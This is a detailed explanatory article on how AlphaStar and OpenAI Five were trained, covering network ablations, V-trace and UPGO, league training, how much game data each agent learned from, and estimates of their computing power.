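Vinyals and colleagues tested the network by starting with a simple version and adding one part at a time. They trained each version to play Protoss by imitation alone and measured how often it beat the "elite" bot, a computer opponent that comes with the game.

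| Network | Games won against the elite bot |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| + action delays | 7% |
| + pointer network | 36% |
| + transformer | 71% |
| + scatter connections | 87% |

The combined gain is very large, but the gain from each part is harder to interpret. Each row includes all the additions above it, so a part's contribution may depend on when it was added. For example, the transformer might have added less than 35 points to a network without a pointer network.

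The experiment also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepMind chose the parts by how well they worked in imitation, which is much quicker to measure than performance in a league of changing opponents. Yekun's reasoning is that a network that is good at imitation is likely to be good at reinforcement learning too. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether a simpler network would have caught up after weeks of play. It also leaves out the LSTM, so it can't answer the question about memory.

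### From imitation to reinforcement learning

AlphaStar first learns to imitate recorded human games, using a separate network for each race, and then trains by reinforcement learning. The league, usually described as the third stage, runs during reinforcement learning and supplies the opponents.

In reinforcement learning, AlphaStar receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for distant rewards. OpenAI Five was guided by a list of smaller rewards, but AlphaStar gets most of its guidance from human play, in three ways.

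AlphaStar starts reinforcement learning with the parameters it learned by imitation, so it can already play a reasonable game. Training then penalises it when its action probabilities move away from those of the imitation network. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It pulls the policy towards the imitation network throughout training, whereas PPO limits only the size of each update, so many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

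The remaining guidance comes from z, a summary of a human player's strategy in a recorded game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The network receives z as an extra input. During imitation, z describes the game the network is learning to predict, but the program blanks it out 10% of the time so that the network also learns to play without it.

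In reinforcement learning, the program draws z at random from human games and rewards a main agent for following it. It compares the agent's opening with the plan in z by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the plan is barracks, refinery, factory and the agent builds barracks, factory, the distance is 1. For the rest of z, the program uses the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. Each of these extra rewards has a 25% chance of being active, and in some games the agent receives no z and chooses its own strategy.

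Without z, the agent would abandon strategies that are hard to improve, such as using aircraft, before it became good at them. DeepMind calls this a vicious cycle. Because z regularly makes the agent follow a randomly chosen human strategy, it keeps practising the ones it would otherwise neglect. AlphaStar received no z when it played people on Battle.net.

### Learning from games that are slightly out of date

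The machines that play AlphaStar's training games fetch new parameters every ten seconds, and the system trains on each piece of a game twice. As with OpenAI Five, the policy therefore often learns from actions that an older version of itself chose.

This matters because the results of an old game show how well the old policy played, and the current policy can diverge from it a lot over many steps. If the current policy is 90% as likely as the old one to take each action in a sequence of 50, it is about 0.5% as likely to produce the whole sequence.

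V-trace corrects for this by giving each action a weight,

ρ = min(1, current probability of the action / its probability when the agent took it)

If the old policy took an action with probability 0.20 but the current policy would take it with probability 0.05, the action counts for a quarter as much. If the current probability is 0.40 instead, the ratio of current to old probability is 2, but V-trace caps the weight at 1 so that a few actions can't dominate an update.

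The correction works poorly in StarCraft. V-trace multiplies weights together to judge an action by what happened several steps later, and the product soon falls close to zero. Much of this drop is unnecessary, because actions that count as different can have almost the same effect, such as sending a unit to one of two neighbouring points. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by calculating separate corrections for the action type, the delay and the remaining parts, since each part's ratio is usually closer to 1 than the whole action's.

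They also left the correction out when training the value function, and used a method called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. The value function could learn from the final result of each game, but a single result depends heavily on luck. It could instead learn from its own prediction one step later, which is steadier but may be wrong. TD(λ) mixes the two:

targetₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ) × V(sₜ₊₁) + λ × targetₜ₊₁

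Here V(s) is the predicted result in situation s, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The target is the next prediction when λ is 0 and the actual outcome when λ is 1. With λ at 0.5, a next prediction of 0.2 and a later target of 0.6 give a target of 0.4. Without V-trace's correction, the value function partly describes older versions of the policy, an error DeepMind accepted to reduce noise.

### The upgoing policy update

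A further method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), was new. It helps the agent learn from a good sequence of actions even if a mistake followed. UPGO changes the parameters in the direction

ρₜ × (Gₜ − V(sₜ, z)) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action aₜ more probable, and the weight ρ is the same as in V-trace. The bracket is the advantage, as in PPO, except that G, the measure of how well things went afterwards, has an unusual definition:

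- Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as expected
- Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z) otherwise

The next action is "as good as expected" if its estimated value is at least as high as the value function's prediction just before the action. AlphaStar estimates an action's value from the immediate reward and the value function's prediction one step later.

Suppose an agent's predicted result is 0, about an even chance of winning. The prediction rises to 0.1 when the agent moves its army forward, then to 0.4 when it surrounds some enemy units. Then the agent blunders into a trap, and the prediction drops to −0.2. A return that included the blunder would give the first move a score of −0.2 and discourage it. UPGO includes the surrounding move but stops before the blunder, so the first move scores 0.4 and becomes more likely. If UPGO's return, G, stops right after the blunder, the blunder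 scores −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, so the agent still learns to avoid it.

UPGO is optimistic because it assumes that the agent could have avoided what went wrong. Sometimes the prediction falls because the opponent found a good reply, and the agent's earlier moves were partly responsible. The one-step estimate doesn't distinguish these cases from the agent's own later mistakes. AlphaStar uses UPGO alongside the V-trace update, which doesn't exclude bad outcomes in this way.

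Vinyals and colleagues tested these methods in a simpler setting, using one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10¹⁰ training steps. At the full run's speed of about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, this would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the final AlphaStar. The agents trained against a fixed set of ten opponents taken from early in the league. With V-trace alone, they won 49% of their games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

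Giving the value function the opponent's observations raised the win rate from 22% to 82%, a much bigger difference than UPGO made. This is probably because hidden events make it hard to assign credit. If the opponent loses an important building out of the agent's sight, a value function without the opponent's observations may attribute the agent's improved prospects to whatever it was doing at the time. But the test used fixed opponents, so it doesn't show how much each method matters in a league.

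### The league

Fictitious self-play is an established way to keep self-play from going in circles. The agent plays against all its past versions equally often. In theory, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option a third of the time. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play still didn't produce strong StarCraft agents.

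DeepMind therefore added agents that look for flaws in other agents' play and don't need to be able to beat everyone else. It compares them to friends who help someone practise. The league trains twelve agents at once and regularly saves frozen copies of them, called players, as future opponents.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
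| Purpose | beat everyone | find weaknesses in the main agents | find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | current main agents and saved players | main agents, current or saved | all saved players |
| When the program saves a copy | every 2 billion steps | after winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | after winning over 70% of games against every saved player, or after 2 billion steps |
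| Return to the imitation network | never | after every saved copy | with 25% probability after each saved copy |

Two billion steps take about 11 hours at the full run's speed. A main agent plays 35% of its games against the current main agents, including those of the other races, and 50% against saved players of every kind. It plays the remaining 15% against saved main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If no such opponents exist, it plays the current main agents instead.

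A main exploiter that has just returned to the imitation network may lose almost every game against a current main agent and so learn nothing. When its chance of winning is below 20%, it therefore plays half its games against saved copies of main agents. Once it has found a weakness, or run out of time, the program saves a copy of it and resets it to the imitation network. The reset pushes it towards finding something new, when it might otherwise keep refining one attack or gradually turn into another all-round player.

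The main agents keep playing against the saved copy until they learn to fix the weakness it exploits, and they can face it again later if they forget how.

### How the program picks opponents

With almost 900 saved players by the end, many games would be wasted on opponents that a main agent always beats. The program uses prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which makes the choice depend on the agent's record. If agent A beats player B with probability x, then

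probability of playing B = f(x) / the sum of f for all candidates

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that are hard for A to beat. A larger p gives the hardest opponents a larger share of the games. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own strength. The program uses it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

Suppose there are three candidates, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, the first formula gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The alternative gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Dividing by these totals gives each opponent's share of the games:

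| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | f = (1 − x)² | f = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The effect is greatest when one player in a large league has found a rare weakness. Suppose a main agent beats 899 of 900 saved players 95% of the time but beats the last one only 10% of the time. If it played them all equally often, it would meet that player in about one game in 900, and losing would hardly affect its average. With f = (1 − x)², it meets that player in about 26% of these games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a shift from doing well on average towards doing well against the hardest opponent. They consider this especially important in StarCraft, where the agent with the best average may be easy to exploit.

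### Does the league help?

Vinyals and colleagues tested ways of choosing opponents in the same simplified setting, using only main agents. They measured strength with Elo ratings, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0 and the elite bot scores 603. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
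|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half current version | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play comes within 21 points of the best method, so training against old opponents adds little strength here, but it does prevent an agent from forgetting how to beat them. An agent trained only against its current version typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its predecessors. The mixture combines the strength of self-play with PFSP's better results against past versions.

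Exploiters then made the main agents considerably stronger:

| League | Main agents' Elo | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The population score treats a whole league as one player and measures how well it does against another league when each uses the mix of its agents that is hardest to exploit. The main agents gained 284 Elo points in total, which means the stronger agent should win 67% or 76% of its games, depending on the version of the rating formula. Vinyals and colleagues treat the two versions as roughly equal.

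These results support using exploiters but probably exaggerate their value. A league with exploiters trains more agents at once, so some of the benefit may come from the extra play. The test opponents also included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, and a main agent trained with league exploiters may do better against them partly because it has met similar opponents before.

The full 44-day run offers some evidence that the main agents kept improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. At regular intervals, DeepMind calculated which mixture of saved players was hardest to exploit, and recent players always made up most of it. For instance, one main agent saved on day 20 dropped out of the mixture five days later because newer agents had completely surpassed it. The main agents also got better against 17 agents trained separately to follow particular human strategies,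 such as attacking early with flying units.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But when Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league, they found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. They suggest that an exploiter that starts from the imitation network and explores freely is unlikely to find a successful attack against a strong opponent, even if one exists.

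Both things may have happened, since flaws are also harder to find in a stronger main agent. But the exploiters' failures are weak evidence that few flaws remained. Huang and colleagues point out that human players beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base.

To make the search more effective, Huang and colleagues gave each new exploiter a single human strategy z to work on until its next reset. Some exploiters start from the main agent's latest parameters and refine strategies that already work well for it. Others start from the imitation network and practise strategies that the main agent has trouble carrying out. Huang and colleagues report that these exploiters found more weaknesses and led to a significantly stronger main agent.

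The league changed during 2019. In the version DeepMind presented in January, agents had individual goals, such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a certain unit, and the program could adjust them during training. New agents branched off from existing ones. For its matches against professionals, DeepMind drew several agents from the mixture that was hardest to exploit, so an opponent couldn't prepare for just one style. For the final version, DeepMind replaced the individual goals with three fixed roles and entered a single main agent per race on Battle.net. This was a clearer test of one network, but it removed the protection of switching between agents.

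### How the design differs from OpenAI Five's

Both projects trained a large network with an LSTM by reinforcement learning, but most of the details differ.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 159 million | 139 million, 55 million in play |
| Combining units | max-pooling | transformer |
| Memory | one LSTM layer of 4,096 units | three LSTM layers of 384 units |
| Starting point | random parameters | imitation of human games |
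| Reward | long hand-made list | result of the game, plus rewards for following human strategies |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-trace, TD(λ) and UPGO |
| Opponents | itself and its past versions | league of 12 agents and their saved copies |
| Changes during training | more than 20 surgeries | no surgeries in the final run |

AlphaStar has a more elaborate network and way of choosing opponents than OpenAI Five, but its training history is simpler. DeepMind says that the whole of AlphaStar's final league ran automatically and that it began only with imitation agents, not agents left over from earlier experiments. In this respect it resembles OpenAI's Rerun.

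Vinyals and colleagues stress that OpenAI Five relied on handcrafted rewards, scripted decisions and simplified rules. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, makes a similar comparison in a 2020 thesis and describes AlphaStar as having minimal handcrafting. The comparison is fair with regard to scripts and rules. For example, AlphaStar chooses what to build, while a script handled OpenAI Five's item purchases.

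The contrast is weaker for rewards. OpenAI's team wrote down what it thought good Dota players try to achieve, whereas DeepMind took its guidance from recordings of good StarCraft players. DeepMind still had to decide which features of a strategy to include in z and how to measure whether an agent was following it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these features took knowledge of the game. AlphaStar's method also needs a large supply of human games, which OpenAI Five did not need.

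## How much data did the two agents learn from?

Both agents learned mostly from games they played themselves. OpenAI Five played for about 45,000 years of game time, and the twelve agents in AlphaStar's league played for perhaps 13,000 years between them. AlphaStar also learned from recordings of human games, which add up to only about 20 years but greatly improved its play.

### The human games

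Blizzard has released anonymized replays (recordings) of about 20 million StarCraft II games from its matchmaking service. Researchers had no such collection for the original StarCraft, because no central service gathered its replays. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the research tools for the game, predicted that replays would give reinforcement learning a useful start.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. Mathieu and colleagues give the average length of a game as 11 minutes, so the replays amount to about 20 years of play. DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. These games amount to only about four months of play, but training on them raised the Protoss network's win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96%.

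On Battle.net, the three imitation networks reached an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of players. That is good for an agent that had not yet trained by playing, but it is near the bottom of the range of players it learned from and about 2,500 points below the experts in the second step. A likely reason is that recordings of experts mostly show situations that experts get into, so the network has few examples of what to do after a mistake that an expert would avoid. Reinforcement learning later raised the average rating to about 6,050.

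### What happens without human data

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with less human data or none. They used the same simplified setting as in their league experiments, with one map and only Protoss against Protoss matches.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
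| + penalty for moving away from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| + human strategies to follow (the statistic z) | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was hopeless. The "very easy" bot that comes with the game scores 418 on this scale.

In the middle rows, an agent that started from human play and then trained freely scored only 84 points higher than one that purely imitated humans. Adding the penalty, which discourages the agent from moving away from human play throughout training, raised the score by another 380. Much of the recordings' value therefore came from using them throughout training, not only at the start.

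This test was too short to rule out learning StarCraft from scratch. Each agent trained for at most 10¹⁰ steps, which is no more than about 120 years of play at AlphaStar's average of 370 milliseconds per step. In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years a day. OpenAI reported that its heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, picked up basic ideas such as collecting gold after several hours, and needed several days to play basic human strategies consistently. A Dota agent with only 120 years of experience would have played badly too. The test shows that human data helps a great deal when the amount of play is limited, but not what a hundred times more play would have done.

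### What OpenAI Five got from people

OpenAI Five learned without human games, but its designers put their knowledge of Dota into the reward, the scripts and the observations. In their acknowledgements, Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, a writer of Dota guides, for "guides and builds", meaning recommended lists of items and abilities.

The reward for health shows how detailed this knowledge could be. If a hero has a fraction x of its full health, the program values that health at

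(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

Full health is worth 1, half health about 0.72, and no health 0. Losing the first half of a hero's health lowers this value by 0.28, and losing the rest lowers it by 0.72. Dota players know that health matters most when little of it is left, and the agent didn't have to learn this because it was built into the formula. The designers wrote the formula once and never adjusted it.

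OpenAI Five's observations also include information the agent would otherwise have to work out, such as the time until an approaching projectile hits, the number of creeps standing between two heroes, and whether Roshan is definitely dead. The game doesn't display all of these values, so a script estimates some of them, such as how many creeps are attacking a unit. AlphaStar's list of units also includes the armour upgrades and weapon recharge times of visible enemies, which human players have to remember or work out.

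OpenAI didn't measure how much the observations reduced the amount of play needed for training, but there is some evidence about the reward. When OpenAI trained its earlier one-against-one agent with a reward based only on wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with the detailed reward. In the later test with five heroes, the agent also learned more slowly but could still play.

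*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more recently compared agents trained with and without a detailed reward in a simpler strategy game. Agents with the detailed reward were behind at first, then led by 149 Elo points after 5,000 to 6,000 rounds of training. By round 10,000 their average lead had shrunk to 93 points. It had vanished in two of the four pairs of runs but was still 152 and 219 points in the other two. In these games, a good reward mostly seems to reduce the amount of experience agents need. It is less clear whether it also produces a better final player, which may depend on luck early in training.

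### How long did OpenAI Five play?

In April 2019 OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years, up from about 10,000 at The International the previous August. The technical paper appeared later and doesn't repeat this total, but its details allow a rough check:

225,000 versions × 32 updates × 1.5 million timesteps ÷ 7.5 timesteps per second ≈ 1.44 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 45,600 years

The list of surgeries reaches version 220,076 on 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG, so 225,000 is a reasonable estimate of the version number at the end of training.

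The calculation's weak point is the number of timesteps in each update, which varied between 983,040 and 3,145,728 as machines became available. Berner and colleagues don't give an average, so the figure of 1.5 million is an assumption, and the close match with OpenAI's total is partly luck. The smallest value would make the total 30,000 years and the largest 96,000. The calculation also counts the data the optimizers processed, which is more than the agent played whenever the optimizers used data faster than new data arrived. Still, it shows that 45,000 years is the right order of magnitude.

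OpenAI's average of 250 years a day is consistent with 45,000 years spread over the 180 days when training was running. Over the full ten months, the average is about 150 years a day, because restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest of the time.

The estimate for Rerun is more reliable, because every update used 983,040 timesteps and the optimizers used data at almost the same rate as new data arrived. Rerun reached about version 56,000, which works out to about 7,400 years of play. That is about a sixth as much as OpenAI Five learned from.

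### How long did AlphaStar play?

DeepMind published no total for the final AlphaStar, but the paper gives the speed of training. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second and used every piece of data twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps per second. An estimate for one agent over 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds, is

25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 3.8 million ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,100 years

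For twelve agents, the total is about 13,000 years of play. This assumes that the average wait between steps was 370 milliseconds throughout training, although Vinyals and colleagues report that figure only for finished agents. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a smaller version of AlphaStar built at Tencent, also puts the rate of new data at half the rate of processing. It uses DeepMind's published numbers, so it confirms this reading of the AlphaStar paper but not the speeds.

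The January 2019 version of AlphaStar provides a better check on the estimate that each agent in the final version experienced 25 years of play a day. DeepMind wrote that each January agent experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days, or about 14 years a day. Each agent had 16 of Google's TPU chips in January and 32 in the final run, so an estimate a little under twice the January rate is about what one would expect.

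The table puts these estimates together:

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, one agent | AlphaStar, whole league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game time | 45,000 years | 1,100 years | 13,000 years |
| Timesteps | 11 trillion | 95 billion | 1.1 trillion |

OpenAI Five played over three times as long as AlphaStar's league, but it went through almost ten times as many timesteps because it acted more often. Counting each hero's decisions separately would widen the gap to nearly fifty times. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* counted this way, giving the 2018 rate as 900 years of play a day instead of 180. The same method would put OpenAI Five's total at 225,000 years. It is also debatable whether to compare OpenAI Five with the whole league or with one AlphaStar agent, because each agent updated its parameters only from its own games but depended on the others for good opponents.

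By any of these counts, the agents needed far more practice than people do. Someone who played eight hours a day for 20 years would accumulate less than seven years of continuous play. OpenAI acknowledged that collecting this much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation, and named reducing the amount needed as a next challenge for the field.

### Why the data had to be fresh

Human replays can be reused in training because a player's actions in a recorded game remain valid examples however much the network changes. Mathieu and colleagues typically trained their agents on about 10 billion observations from a collection of 3.5 billion, so they used each one about three times.

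The games an agent plays against itself go out of date quickly because they reflect how an older version played. PPO's 20% limit on changes to an action's probability can also make them useless. Suppose an attack turned out well, but other updates have already raised the probability of attacking from 0.10 to 0.13. That is a 30% increase, so the algorithm learns nothing more from that attack.

Berner and colleagues measured this effect by making data wait in a queue before it reached the optimizers. They defined staleness as how many versions the agent that played was behind the one being trained. Adding about eight versions of staleness, a delay of only a few minutes, slowed learning markedly. This surprised the team, who had expected such a short delay to matter little in a run lasting months. The final system aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

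They also tested how often the optimizers could use the same data. Sample reuse is

rate at which optimizers use data ÷ rate at which new data arrives

The team kept the optimizers the same and changed the number of machines playing games. When the optimizers used each piece of data two or three times on average, learning took about twice as long. With one-eighth of the usual playing machines, this reuse rose to about 6.3, and the agent seemed to get stuck below a TrueSkill rating of 75, worse than the simple hand-written program, which was rated 105. One explanation is overfitting, in which the network learns accidental details of a few games instead of lessons that apply to other games. But fewer machines also meant fewer games in progress, so a lack of variety may have caused some of the damage.

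Doubling the number of machines playing the game helped a little, even though the optimizers then left much of the data unused. It helped because the optimizers pick samples at random, and a larger supply makes repeats rarer. When each sample is used once on average, roughly 37% of samples are never picked and 26% are picked more than once.

These experiments covered only about the first week of training, at one-eighth of Rerun's scale, and most settings had a single run. They are good evidence that PPO needs fresh data early on, but weaker evidence about expert play or other algorithms. AlphaStar deliberately used its data twice, with V-trace to correct for some of the mismatch. The speeds that Han and colleagues report imply that TStarBot-X used each piece of data about five times, and it still learned to beat Grandmaster players. But it started by learning from human games, so it never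 had to learn the basics this way.

### Why this takes so many machines

The only practical way to get enough fresh data is to play a huge number of games at once. If a few machines played slowly and stored their games, the early ones would be out of date before there were enough. A single machine can't play fast enough either. According to OpenAI, Dota's rules take milliseconds to compute for each frame, whereas those of chess and Go take nanoseconds.

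OpenAI Five gained 250 years of experience a day, about 91,000 times faster than real time. Each game ran at about half speed, so this took around 180,000 simultaneous games, or half as many if OpenAI counted the two teams' experience separately. AlphaStar ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent, or 192,000 in all.

All these games also need the latest parameters. In OpenAI's system, sending a new version to the games and getting the resulting data back takes one to two minutes. If any part of this loop slows down, the optimizers have to train on older data or reuse data they already have.

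Berner and colleagues also tested a version of the system that trained only on games played with the current parameters and used each sample only once. It learned about as much from each update but took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill rating of 150. The normal system uses slightly old data so that the playing machines and the optimizers can work at the same time.

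## How much computing power did they use?

By the time OpenAI Five beat OG, updating its network had taken about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Updating the networks in AlphaStar's league took roughly 10²³, though that figure depends on a guess about how much of its chips' peak speed was used. Neither figure includes choosing moves or running the games, which used most of the machines.

### The unit

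OpenAI measures training in petaflop/s-days, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. One petaflop/s-day comes to

10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a survey of the computing power behind well-known AI results, compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour. The unit measures total computation, so a system that runs at a tenth of the speed for ten times as long uses the same amount.

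Training OpenAI Five used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations (range 6.2 to 7.1 × 10²²). Berner and colleagues report that the total had reached 820 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI stopped training, nine days after the match against OG.

### How OpenAI counted

The team split the training history into segments, with a new one after every major surgery or change in batch size (the number of timesteps that go into one update). For each segment they calculated

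operations = updates × GPUs × operations per GPU in each update

and then added up the segments. A profiling tool in TensorFlow, the software that ran the network, supplied the last number.

Rerun is easier to check because its batch size never changed. Each GPU handled 1,920 timesteps per update, so a batch of 983,040 timesteps required 512 GPUs. Rerun produced about 56,000 versions, with 32 updates each, and used 150 petaflop/s-days. This works out to 14 trillion operations per GPU in each update, or about 1.5 billion for each hero at each timestep.

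A common rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Running a network once takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. For 159 million parameters, the total is 0.95 billion operations. OpenAI's figure should be somewhat higher, because the parts of the network that read the list of units use the same parameters many times per timestep.

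Berner and colleagues estimate their error at 5–10%, but call that error figure very crude. Much of the uncertainty is about what to count. The profiler counts some bookkeeping, such as logging and checks for invalid numbers, but leaves out work that the optimizer machines do on ordinary processors. The team also used a simplified history of the training run that skips some crashes and restarts.

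### What the count leaves out

The 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the optimizer GPUs, which accounted for less than a third of the cost of the training run:

| Part of the system | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| GPUs updating the network | about 30% |
| GPUs choosing moves | about 30% |
| Processors running the games | about 30% |
| Controllers, skill ratings and other overhead | about 10% |

The whole run therefore cost about 3.3 times as much as the part that the headline figure measures.

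The figure also omits small studies, false starts and idle machines, as is normal practice. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) records only the final training run of each system, because papers often don't report the earlier ones. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing power as its final run. That evidence comes mostly from language models, so it is only a rough guide to game-playing agents.

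Surgery makes it hard to decide what counts as the "final run". Suppose the game changes after a team has trained an agent for five months. The total includes those five months if the team uses surgery and carries on, but not if it starts again, although it uses exactly the same machines for the same time either way. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking OpenAI Five's figure "with a large grain of salt", but Rerun's figure doesn't have this problem.

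### AlphaStar's hardware

DeepMind published no total for the computing power AlphaStar used, but Vinyals and colleagues describe the machines it trained on. These used tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks. A third-generation TPU device has four chips with two cores each.

| | One agent | All twelve agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous matches | 16,000 | 192,000 |
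| Processors running the matches (28 cores each) | about 150 | about 1,800 |
| TPU devices choosing moves | 16 | 192 |
| TPU devices updating the network | 16 | 192 |

The matches ran on preemptible processors, which the data centre could reclaim at any time for other work. For each move, a match sent a request to one of the TPU devices, which processed many requests at once. The other 16 devices worked together as one 128-core learner. This setup ran for 44 days, and additional processors ran games to compare the agents.

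Playing takes far less hardware than training. On Battle.net, each finished agent ran on a single high-end consumer GPU.

### Estimating AlphaStar's total

When a developer doesn't report the number of operations used in training, an outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and their utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed they achieve. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI usually assumes 33% for GPUs.

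The pseudonymous writer alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, applied this method to AlphaStar, with a top speed of 420 trillion operations per second for each TPU device:

1. Twelve agents with 32 devices each make 384 devices.
2. At top speed, 384 devices perform 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
3. Over 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds, that comes to 6.1 × 10²³ operations.
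4. At 33% utilisation, the total is 2.0 × 10²³ operations, or about 2,340 petaflop/s-days.

Robi Rahman, an Epoch AI researcher who co-wrote the cost study above, disputed this in a comment. He put the total at 6 × 10²² and said that alexlyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold four of them. Rahman's total is about right if each agent had 32 single chips. The AlphaStar paper's summary says only that each agent used "32 third-generation tensor processing units", which could mean chips or boards. But the methods section describes 16 devices of eight cores and a learner of 128 cores, which adds up to 32 four-chip boards, so the higher estimate fits the paper better.

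Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of over 3,700 models, according to its page *AI scaling*. Its guide to the database, *Estimation*, explains that staff enter the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they count operations if they can, and if not, they use the same hardware method with a typical utilisation of 30–50%. For AlphaStar's 384 devices, that gives 1.8 to 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of three. Rahman and alexlyzhov interpreted "TPU" differently, and that alone makes their figures differ by slightly more than a factor of three.

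Miscounting the agents can cause a larger error. A reader replying to alexlyzhov cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the January 2019 version of AlphaStar, twelve times the total for the final version. That estimate was based on 600 agents each training on 16 TPUs for the full 14 days. As alexlyzhov pointed out, the 600 were probably saved at different stages of training and did not all train throughout. The final league likewise included almost 900 saved players, but only twelve trained at a time.

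### Putting the two on the same basis

The figures for OpenAI Five (770 petaflop/s-days) and AlphaStar (2,340) aren't directly comparable because they cover different parts of the work. AlphaStar's figure is three times as large, but it includes all 384 devices, half of which were choosing moves. OpenAI's figure leaves out the GPUs that did this job.

To make the figures comparable, one can either count only the learners, which halves AlphaStar's total, or add the GPUs that chose OpenAI Five's moves. OpenAI had about as many of these as optimizer GPUs, so adding them roughly doubles its total if they worked at the same rate.

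| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the networks | 770 petaflop/s-days | about 1,170 |
| Choosing moves | about 770 | about 1,170 |
| Both | about 1,540 | about 2,340 |
| Both, in operations | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |

Either way, AlphaStar used about 1.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI Five, not three times. The estimates in the row for choosing moves are probably too high for both systems, because running a network takes a third as much arithmetic as training it on the same data. The chips that choose moves also have to respond quickly, so they are less likely to run at full capacity.

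Even the factor of 1.5 is uncertain, because OpenAI counted operations, while the AlphaStar figure is based on an assumed utilisation of 33%. If the actual utilisation was below about 22%, AlphaStar's learners did less computation than OpenAI Five's optimizers.

The published training speed can be used to partly check this estimate. Each AlphaStar learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so at 33% utilisation it would have performed about 44 billion operations per step. That is 30 times as many as Rerun performed per hero and timestep. Some of the difference must be real, because AlphaStar applies its transformer to as many as 512 units and its convolutional layers to every part of a map, whereas most of OpenAI Five's parameters are in an LSTM that runs once per timestep. But a factor of 30 is large, and the TPUs' utilisation may well have been lower than the estimate assumes.

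OpenAI checked the hardware method against direct counts for several systems. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the hardware method gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the count gave 0.0054. For a much larger project that searched for good network designs, the results were 31 and 22. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and the AlphaStar estimate is no more reliable than that. As far as anyone can tell from the published figures, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar therefore used similar amounts of computing power.

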